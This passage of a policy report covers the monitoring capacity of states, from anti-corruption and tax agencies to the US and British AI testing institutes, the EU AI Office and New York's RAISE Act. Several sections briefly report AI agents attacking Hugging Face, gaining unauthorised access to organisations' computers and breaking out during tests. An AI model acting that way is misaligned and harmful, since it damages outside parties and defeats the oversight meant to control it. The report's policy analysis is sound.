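Politics explains much of the rest. Some members of the government may profit from the theft. Besley and Persson's argument about unstable governments applies especially here, because a state that can't pay its soldiers or teachers is more likely to be unstable. Giving more money only to auditors might not reduce theft, since their cases would pile up in the same slow courts.

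Monitoring also uses up some of the capacity it is meant to protect. Rich (2022) argues in *Outsourcing Bureaucracy to Evade Accountability* that accountability initiatives aimed at corruption can hinder the development of capable agencies. A large ministry can spare an accountant to answer auditors' questions more easily than an office with only three competent accountants.

### Agencies that copy the form without the function

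A government under pressure to control corruption can create an agency that looks like a successful foreign one but cannot do its job. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this "isomorphic mimicry". They borrow the idea partly from biology, where a harmless snake may be safer if it has the colours of a venomous one.

Donors and lenders often reward governments for imitating working institutions. An official from a development bank can confirm in an afternoon that a country has passed an anti-corruption law and opened an office, but finding out whether the office works may take years. A government can therefore collect the next instalment of a loan before anyone knows. In Uganda, a well-known example, the monitoring organisation Global Integrity gave the country's anti-corruption laws almost full marks but rated their implementation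 far lower.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving an organisation tasks too demanding for its present strength. Suppose a new agency with 12 investigators has to check the wealth of 50,000 officials. It will probably file the declarations unread and may learn to hide this. If it had to check only the 200 most senior officials, it might do so properly and expand later. A poor country that copied a long foreign law on AI before hiring any engineers would run the same risk.

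An unfunded agency can still be useful. The US Chemical Safety Board existed only on paper for about seven years, but when the money came, it already had a law that protected its independence. Reformers in a poor country might also find it easier to fund a dormant agency than to pass a new law. An unfunded agency is more dangerous when it has an office and a website, because donors and voters may then believe it is doing its job.

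### Starting with the tax office

A low-capacity state can start building capacity with enforcement that pays for itself. Indonesia did this by moving the largest corporate taxpayers in each region into special tax offices, which had far more staff per firm than ordinary ones. *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) estimates that this increased tax revenue from the firms by 128% over six years. To raise as much by changing the tax rate, the government would have had to increase the marginal rate on all companies by about 8 percentage points. The government selected the firms by size rather than at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers matched them with similar firms that stayed in ordinary offices.

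This kind of reform suits a weak state because it puts a few good officials where they can collect the most revenue. Politicians also have more reason to fund it, since the revenue may arrive while they are still in office and the officials investigate companies rather than the politicians' colleagues. The reform would be much harder where the president's relatives own the largest companies.

Even poorer states can sometimes make a credible threat of enforcement. J-PAL reports that firms in Ethiopia paid more tax after a letter warning of audits and penalties than after one appealing to their honesty and patriotism. In Rwanda, a similar warning raised revenue only among smaller taxpayers, perhaps because larger firms had better accountants or connections.

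Rewarding tax collectors is riskier. In Pakistan, a scheme that gave property tax inspectors and their staff a share of any new revenue increased the growth of collections by 46% after two years. It also increased the bribes some property owners paid, because an inspector who gains from raising a tax bill can ask for a larger bribe not to raise it.

More revenue doesn't guarantee an honest government. Better tax enforcement removes one excuse for not funding auditors, but it gives a government no new reason to want them. A ruler can spend the extra money on the army or use the improved tax office against his opponents.

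### Guatemala's borrowed investigators

Guatemala let foreign donors pay for its investigators, and for some years this worked well. In 2006 the government and the United Nations agreed to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG). It began work the following year under a foreign commissioner, with money from the United States, European countries and other donors. CICIG could not try anyone. Its staff investigated alongside Guatemalan prosecutors, who took the cases to Guatemalan courts.

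In April 2015, CICIG and the prosecutors exposed a network of customs officials who took bribes from importers in exchange for lower duties. The scheme was a clear example of the capacity trap, since it deprived the state of revenue that could have paid for its own investigators. After months of protests, the vice president and then the president, Otto Pérez Molina, resigned. A court convicted both in 2022.

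The next elected president, Jimmy Morales, had campaigned as an honest outsider. CICIG then investigated his brother, his son and his campaign's financing. In 2017 he ordered the commissioner, Iván Velásquez, to leave the country, but the constitutional court blocked the order. The following year he announced he would not renew CICIG's mandate and barred Velásquez from returning. CICIG closed in September 2019. In 2021 the attorney general dismissed the prosecutor who headed the unit that had worked with CICIG. The prosecutor fled abroad, as did dozens of other prosecutors and judges.

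Because foreign donors funded CICIG, President Morales could not weaken it by freezing or delaying its budget, as governments usually do with watchdogs. But CICIG still harmed him politically, and he had the power to end its mandate, which he did. The donors weren't entirely dependable either. In 2018, US Senator Marco Rubio held up $6 million of US funding over CICIG's handling of a case involving a Russian family.

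CICIG still achieved more than the World Bank's forensic audit in Kenya. It had prosecutors willing to use its evidence and, for a time, judges willing to hear their cases. This suggests outsiders can supply some of the missing capacity where part of the justice system already works. A longer mandate that no single president could end might have protected CICIG for longer, but few governments would agree to one.

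### Monitoring by telephone

The cheapest approach is to ask citizens whether they received what the state owed them. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began giving farmers cash support through local agricultural officers. In randomly selected areas, officers learned that somebody would phone farmers to measure how well the scheme was working. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that this announcement reduced the number of farmers who did not receive their money by 7.8%.

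That is a small improvement, since about 92 of every 100 farmers who would have missed out still did. But the scheme was transferring nearly $1 billion to 5.7 million farmers, and the monitoring cost only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered. Olken's audits in Java cost about 72 cents per dollar of theft they prevented. The comparison is rough, since an undelivered payment isn't necessarily a stolen one, but a poor state could afford the calls long before it could afford teams of auditors.

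The calls also avoided the problem that ruined the scheme in Udaipur, because no supervisor could mark a payment as exempt. It is less certain that the effect would last. If nothing ever happened to the officers with the worst results, they might stop caring about the calls, as the nurses stopped caring about the clocks.

Telephone monitoring works best when the citizen knows the answer. A farmer knows whether a payment arrived and a patient knows whether the clinic was open, but neither can tell whether the ministry paid too much for the clinic's roof or whether a factory upstream is polluting the river at night. The state still needs people with technical training and the power to demand documents for those questions.

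## The government institutes that test advanced AI in the United States and Britain

Rich countries can also lack the capacity to monitor advanced AI, because few people have the necessary skills and most of them work for the companies that need monitoring. Governments struggle to hire the specialists who can find out whether a new model could help someone break into a power company or make a virus more dangerous. This work falls mainly to two institutes, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, which do similar jobs on very different budgets. Neither can compel frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to do anything.

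### What the institutes can and cannot do

Evaluators at both institutes try to find out what a malicious user could do with a model. They might have it attack a simulated computer network to see how far it gets, or ask it the questions that someone building a biological weapon would need answered. They also try to get around its safeguards. Ideally they do this before the model's release, while the developer can still fix what they find.

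CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, CAISI tests commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyses leading Chinese models and assesses how fast AI is progressing. It also manages voluntary agreements under which developers let it test their models. No statute sets out these duties, so an administration can rename or redirect CAISI without a new law. AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own either.

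Neither institute can impose a fine, delay a release or require developers to provide a model for testing. The institutes can still matter if developers want to fix the flaws that testing reveals, or if officials who have such powers listen to them.

In mid-2026 AISI seemed to be doing better on both counts. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the safety documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since developers choose what to publish and some American findings may be classified. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, so the publication isn't neutral. The article also describes links that AISI has and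 CAISI lacks. AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

CAISI had little influence even when the US government used its powers. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic's newest models went offline. CAISI is part of that department and had apparently tested the technology days earlier. Yet Transformer reports that presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders competed to shape the decision, and that the test results seem to have counted for little.

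### Two press ratios for one British budget

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 spending deal gave NIST $55 million for AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

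AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, if two 2026 articles are right about how its funding compares with CAISI's. In July, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put CAISI's at about one-eighth of AISI's. The ratios differ because the articles count CAISI's funding differently. Transformer counts $15 million, which includes a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Almost six times that total is a little under $90 million. The Associated Press counts only the appropriation, and eight times that is $80 million.

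Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. By its figures, AISI has up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on higher salaries, computing power or outside contracts.

Many of the funding figures in the American debate are proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsors H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize a larger budget for it. He thinks CAISI needs even more than the bill would authorize.

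| Amount per year | What it is | Status in late 2026 |
|---:|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's 2026 appropriation | Enacted, as a maximum |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan | Available in 2026 |
| $20 million | Authorization in H.R. 9363 | Approved in committee |
| $27 million | White House request for CAISI for 2027 | Proposed |
| $80–90 million | AISI's budget | Implied by the press ratios |
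| About $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of CAISI's needs | Amendment withdrawn |

### Salaries, computing power and access

The White House request would pay for 34 new posts at CAISI, including five "AI evaluations scientists" and two "senior cyber offense specialists". NIST lists a salary of $143,913 or $169,279 for every post except three in administration. These are good salaries for civil servants, but someone with a hypothetical offer of $500,000 a year in pay and shares from a developer would give up more than $330,000 a year by choosing the government.

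Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told Congress in July 2026 that evaluators can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". This would give it staff who know how developers currently work, but they would leave at about the time they had learned the job. Evaluators who expect to return to a developer also have a reason not to annoy one, which is a familiar way for a monitoring body to be captured and come to serve the interests of those it monitors.

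The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would ease the pay problem for a few people. It would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. Fifteen people at that rate would cost more than $4 million a year, over a fifth of the $20 million the bill authorizes, before benefits or equipment.

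Hiring also takes time, so NIST assumes in its request that a quarter of the new salary money will go unspent in the first year. Salaries and benefits would take about $5.1 million of the $16 million increase. The rest includes $3 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services and $1.8 million for equipment.

Institutes need computing power to run each task many times, because a model that fails nineteen times may succeed on the twentieth. Suppose an institute gives a model 200 long tasks, runs each one 20 times and pays $50 a run. The test costs $200,000. If the institute tests twelve models a year, each with and without safeguards, it pays $4.8 million, nearly half of CAISI's appropriation.

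People then have to read the results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without human prompting), told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final answer. An agent asked to book a flight might book the right one but make a huge mistake along the way, which an evaluator would find only by examining every step.

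Even a well-funded institute depends on developers for access to their models. A developer that submits a model voluntarily can decide which version to send, how long to provide access, and whether to switch off the model's safeguards for the test. It can also stop cooperating. H.R. 9363 would encourage developers to share more by barring federal, state and local governments from using what they hand over to regulate their related activities. It would also bar CAISI from publishing the information without the developer's consent. These protections might well lead to better tests, but if CAISI found evidence in a developer's files that the developer was breaking a state safety law, the state's regulator couldn't use that evidence.

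### CAISI's changes of name and leadership

The Biden administration set up the American institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, although Obernolte said many of the institute's functions had stayed the same.

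In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Such conflicts are hard to avoid when hiring from industry, because almost anyone qualified to run CAISI has worked for a developer that some politician distrusts.

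In May the Commerce Department took down a web page section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also acting as CAISI's director. By then the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

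A shortage of money explains little of this. CAISI can publish a finished report almost for free, and its budget already covered a director. The halt to publication also undercut the administration's own budget request, which includes $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations. NIST measures the benefit of the larger budget by the number of reports published. It promises eight reports in 2027 and twelve by 2029 with the increase, compared with four and five without it. Congress can't check whether it got what it paid for if CAISI can't publish.

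CAISI may have good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and a developer may need time to repair a flaw. But CAISI could publish a summary after the repair, as security researchers often do. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped.

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute. Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

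CAISI's official purpose gives the critics some support. In its request, NIST justifies the new money as a way to accelerate American AI and its "technological and marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors. An evaluator can easily pursue that aim while testing a Chinese model, but the aim becomes awkward when the dangerous model is American and the evaluator answers to people who want to sell it abroad.

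### The bill that would put CAISI into law

H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would make it harder to leave CAISI out of a decision like the one about Mythos.

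The bill would leave CAISI's powers almost as they are. Developers would still choose whether to submit their models, and the bill explicitly denies the director regulatory or enforcement authority. The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, so the halt to publication would remain legal. The law would expire after five years.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 specially paid experts. Chairman Brian Babin said he also favoured more money but didn't want to endanger the bill's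 progress.

Two sources told Transformer, however, that a House rule capped the new money the bill could authorize at $20 million, which stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call and FedScoop are probably right that Obernolte offered the larger sum at the meeting, since both report it. The cap may still explain why he had to withdraw the offer.

In July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face, Obernolte told Kratsios that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources but did not give a figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported the amendment.

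The bill would authorize $20 million, less than the $27 million the White House requested for 2027. Because an authorization works partly as a ceiling, passing the bill unchanged could give opponents of the larger sum a procedural argument against it. Even if the bill passes, CAISI could still receive only $10 million a year for the five years before the authorization expires.

Earlier attempts suggest that a unanimous committee vote does little to help a bill become law. In February 2026, four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also put CAISI into law and make it easier to hire technical experts. A version had already passed a Senate committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

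### The fiscal 2027 budget

The White House proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by ending funding for local projects that members of Congress had chosen. Within NIST, it requested a programme increase only for CAISI, from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from NIST's budget office, gives the higher figure as $28 million. The difference probably comes from inflation, since NIST's total AI funding would rise by $17 million from the 2026 level, or $16 million after adjusting for rising costs.

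In May the House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce Department spending bill 32 to 28, along party lines (Bloomberg Tax, *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill*, 2026). The committee's bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), would give NIST $1 billion for research, including $275 million for local projects. That would leave about $725 million for NIST's own laboratories, down from $844 million in 2026.

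The bill's paragraphs on NIST don't mention CAISI. Appropriators usually put sums this small in the document that accompanies a bill, and agencies normally follow the instructions in it. If NIST gave CAISI the full $27 million under the House bill, its other laboratory programmes would have about $135 million less than in 2026, so their directors have good reason to argue against it.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) didn't release the text of its own bill until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the bill provides $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields NIST should support. The summary gives no figure for CAISI. The NIST total leaves room for a bigger CAISI but doesn't guarantee one.

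Both committees would give much more money to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. It would get $450 million under the House bill and $414 million under the Senate's. The bureau's work covers far more than AI, so its budget is a poor guide to how much CAISI needs. But the bills show that Congress will pay for technical enforcement at the Commerce Department when an agency has legal powers and a clear connection to national security.

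A continuing resolution kept the government running until December 11, 2026. At last year's rate, CAISI would get just under $2 million for the 72 days from October 1, compared with $5.3 million at the rate the White House had requested. The institute could keep its existing staff on the smaller amount, but it couldn't responsibly hire 34 more people for posts that Congress might never fund. At the start of December, Congress still had to pass a full-year appropriation or another stopgap.

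A stopgap lasting into 2027 would leave the final decision to a different Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). H.R. 9363, like any other bill, will lapse if it hasn't become law when the old Congress ends in January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Incoming Democratic leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, but that doesn't commit them to funding CAISI.

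### Why Britain spends more

Partisan hostility does not explain CAISI's small budget well. Congress provided $10 million under President Biden and the same under President Trump, whose White House then asked for much more. Democrats and Republicans on the Science Committee both favour an increase. Even *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argues that CAISI needs more capacity. Politics explains much better why CAISI lost a director and stopped publishing.

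Industry lobbying doesn't explain the budget either. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and AI companies signed a letter organised by the advocacy group ARI supporting more money for NIST. Their support is understandable because CAISI can't stop a release, and a developer whose model has passed a government test can tell customers so. Developers may also hope that voluntary testing will make compulsory rules seem unnecessary. They might be less supportive of an institute that could keep a product off the market.

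CAISI's place in government probably matters more. Its money comes from a shrinking research account that also funds work on quantum physics and manufacturing. The legislators who praise CAISI mostly sit on the committee that writes its mandate, while a different committee divides the money. British ministers who create an institute can usually be sure of funding it, because the government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons. The Commerce Department also has a mission to promote business, and some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the departments responsible for energy, defence or foreign affairs. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, but a move could disrupt CAISI's small team for a year or more.

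The two institutes also started at different points in the budget cycle. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI and later turned it into AISI, so the institute began with money, staff and a prime minister who wanted results for an international summit. The American institute opened after fiscal 2024 had begun. Congress gave it $10 million for that year and the same amount under the year-long continuing resolution for fiscal 2025. By 2026 this start-up sum had become its normal budget.

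A focus on security may also have helped AISI get funding. It changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Ministers can defend spending on protection against hackers and biological weapons more easily than spending on a vaguer idea of safe AI. CAISI uses the same threats to justify its funding request for 2027.

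But treating AI as a security matter can also make monitoring more secret. The president has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that this approach favours executive discretion and secrecy over addressing risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. If CAISI gets more money on these terms, the public may learn less about its work than it did from the original $10 million office.

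Timing and CAISI's placement within NIST seem to explain most of the difference in funding. Neither is hard to change. Congress could give CAISI its own line in the appropriations bill, as it already does for some NIST programmes, including a $37 million manufacturing network.

### Whether a small institute is enough

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so twenty excellent evaluators might cover them adequately, whereas an inspectorate with 400 chemical sites needs many inspectors. According to Transformer, CAISI already has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. Rapid growth could lower the quality of the staff and leave managers recruiting instead of testing.

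Developers also test their own models and hire outside evaluators, and in September 2026 several of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes external audits. CAISI could check samples of that work and reserve its own tests for areas where it has secret knowledge, such as nuclear weapons. It can also share results with AISI under an existing agreement, so it gains little by spending $200,000 to find a flaw in an American model that British evaluators have already found.

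The best argument for keeping CAISI small is that a larger CAISI would still lack authority. Running ten times as many tests won't deter anyone if developers and officials can ignore the results. On this view, Congress should decide what happens when a model fails a test before it sets the budget. Obernolte's admission that nobody knows the right figure also supports setting the budget later.

These arguments are a stronger case for caution about spending $100 million than for spending $10 million. Even a few companies can create a lot of testing work, because models change quickly and each new version may need another test. NIST expects only four published reports a year without more money. Tests by developers and the auditors they hire are useful, but someone independent has to be able to judge the quality of those tests, which requires people who could have run them themselves.

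Congress can also pay for more expertise at CAISI before it settles the center's powers. A future law that required testing would be hard to apply if the government only started hiring evaluators on the day it took effect. The American government has already restricted a model through export controls, and it needs good evidence before it does so again.

Relying on Britain is risky too. AISI depends on the same voluntary access, and an American developer could withdraw that access after a dispute with a foreign government. British ministers also set AISI's priorities and could cut its budget for reasons unrelated to the United States. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that because the leading developers are American, the United States should be able to do what AISI does.

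## The regulators that must enforce AI laws

A developer can legally refuse to let CAISI or AISI test a model. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents, test a model and fine a company that obstructs it. But legislators in Europe and the United States have described such powers in much more detail than the staff and money needed to use them.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

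The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from AI systems built for a particular use, such as sorting job applications. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. Those companies have had duties under the act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

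*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the office demand documentation and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the office can require a company to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

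The office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34, so about half of the staff worked outside these two teams. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which is roughly the size of the compliance team alone.

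The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to these two teams, the teams would grow from 72 people to 110. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office also started with less money than AISI. It initially had €46.5 million (about $55 million), compared with AISI's £100 million (about $135 million), according to Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British government also freed AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy, and at least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year.

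In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. Under this law, the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model therefore falls to the AI Office rather than to a national regulator.

Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission plans to save effort differently, by placing more trust in companies that sign its voluntary code of practice and sending them fewer information requests than those, like Meta, that don't. Gujarat's pollution regulator similarly sent inspectors to the plants it expected to pollute most, and the Commission's plan depends just as much on the regulator guessing correctly. Signing is weak evidence that a company is safe, since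 OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but that was a Saturday, so August 24 is more likely.

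One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes the office's security requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, which the office judged insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty may be that the act mainly regulates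 models that companies put on the European market, whereas these agents broke out during tests.

The small office started quickly, which weakens the claim that it can't act without more people. But letters take the least work of any part of an investigation. With more than 30 companies in the copyright set alone, the compliance team has about one person for each reply. Investigating one large developer could occupy several lawyers and engineers for a year, and the developer can afford to hire many more.

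The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Without them, it would have to rely largely on what the companies tell it or on outside evaluators. Christoph warns that few people outside the companies are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

The closest precedent for the AI Office is the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect, but it fined nobody in the first year. The team responsible had more staff than the AI Office, years of experience with competition law and funding from a fee on the platforms. The AI Office must also expect opposition from Washington. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". A larger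 budget would not help the office if the Commission became afraid to use its powers.

### Article 70 and the national authorities

The 27 member states enforce the rules for most other AI systems. Each state must choose at least one market surveillance authority, which acts against products that break the rules. Each state must also choose a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify products.

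The current text of the act, in the European Commission's *Article 70*, requires states to provide their authorities with "adequate technical, financial and human resources". The authorities need enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards. States must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' money and staff. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, which may make recommendations.

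The article sets no minimum budget or number of staff, and each government both decides the budget and assesses whether it is adequate. The Commission can take a state to the EU's highest court for breaking EU law, but it would have to argue that, say, four inspectors are too few. EU data protection law also requires governments to fund their regulators properly. Enforcement of that law has been slow, and critics still say some of the regulators have too few resources.

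EU member states had until August 2, 2025 to designate their AI authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026, the European Commission's public list named a contact authority for only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

A tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, shows that nine states had designated both kinds of authority by June 17, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Twelve had chosen one or had plans, and six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, Italy's in October 2025 and Finland's in January 2026. Germany's cabinet adopted a draft in February 2026, but parliament still had to pass it.

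However, all 27 states had identified the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the act. Belgium and Germany each listed 20. These lists consist mostly of ombudsmen, equality bodies and data protection offices that already existed, so governments could complete them without hiring anyone.

The same may be true of many market surveillance authorities. Ireland gave the job to 15 existing bodies, and Finland divided it among agencies responsible for subjects such as energy, transport and medicines. Some of these agencies may have hired AI specialists, while others may have assigned the work to someone who already had a full-time job. Article 70 doesn't require states to publish their reports on staff and money, so it is much easier for outsiders to find out how many authorities there are than how many inspectors they employ.

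### How missing authorities helped delay the rules

The strictest national duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. They were due to apply from August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

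When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the late designation of national authorities and certifying organisations, as well as the lack of technical standards. A certifying organisation needs approval from a notifying authority, which many states hadn't appointed, so a company could have been legally required to get a certificate that nobody in its country could issue.

Companies had also lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and the standards would have been late even if every state had met its deadline. Governments that failed to set up their regulators on time helped create the case for postponing the law, but they were probably not the main cause. The original proposal tied the new start date partly to the readiness of standards and certification, but the final law sets fixed dates. Unless the law is amended again, states that still have no working authority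 in December 2027 will have rules that nobody enforces.

### New York's office for frontier developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services specifically to regulate frontier developers. The office reports to the head of that department, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

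*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the duties of developers and the office. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. They must also file a statement of who owns them and renew it every two years. The office handles these documents, receives incident reports, writes regulations and, from 2028, reports to the governor and legislature.

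The number of documents should be manageable. If ten developers qualified (an invented figure), they would send at most 40 risk summaries a year, which four or five capable people could read. But those people would need to understand AI well enough to notice that an assessment had skipped the most important test, and the department usually supervises banks and insurers.

Rulemaking may take more staff time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act is closer to California's law but still leaves the department broad authority to work out the details. The department's staff will have to write rules that can survive a challenge from some of the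 world's best-funded companies.

The office can fine a developer only for missing or false ownership statements, at $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. For more serious breaches, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general's office also needs lawyers who can take on an AI case.

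Wiley Rein's summary doesn't give a staff size or budget for the new office. The department has an advantage over most state agencies because it charges most of its costs to the companies it supervises. But banks and insurers would have good reason to object to paying for the supervision of AI developers, so the office needs either a charge on the developers or money from the state budget.

### A federal bill with powers but little money

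The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a much more powerful regulator in the Commerce Department. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte, and went to two committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days, this official would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, set rules for licensing the private organisations that verify them, define which changes to a model count as substantial and open a channel for incident reports. After that, the under secretary would review every incident report from a developer, update the framework rules each year as necessary and decide disputes over what developers may black out in public reports.

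The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the department would have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. Anyone who disobeyed the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Such an order would end up in court, so the department would need engineers who could defend their findings against the developer's own.

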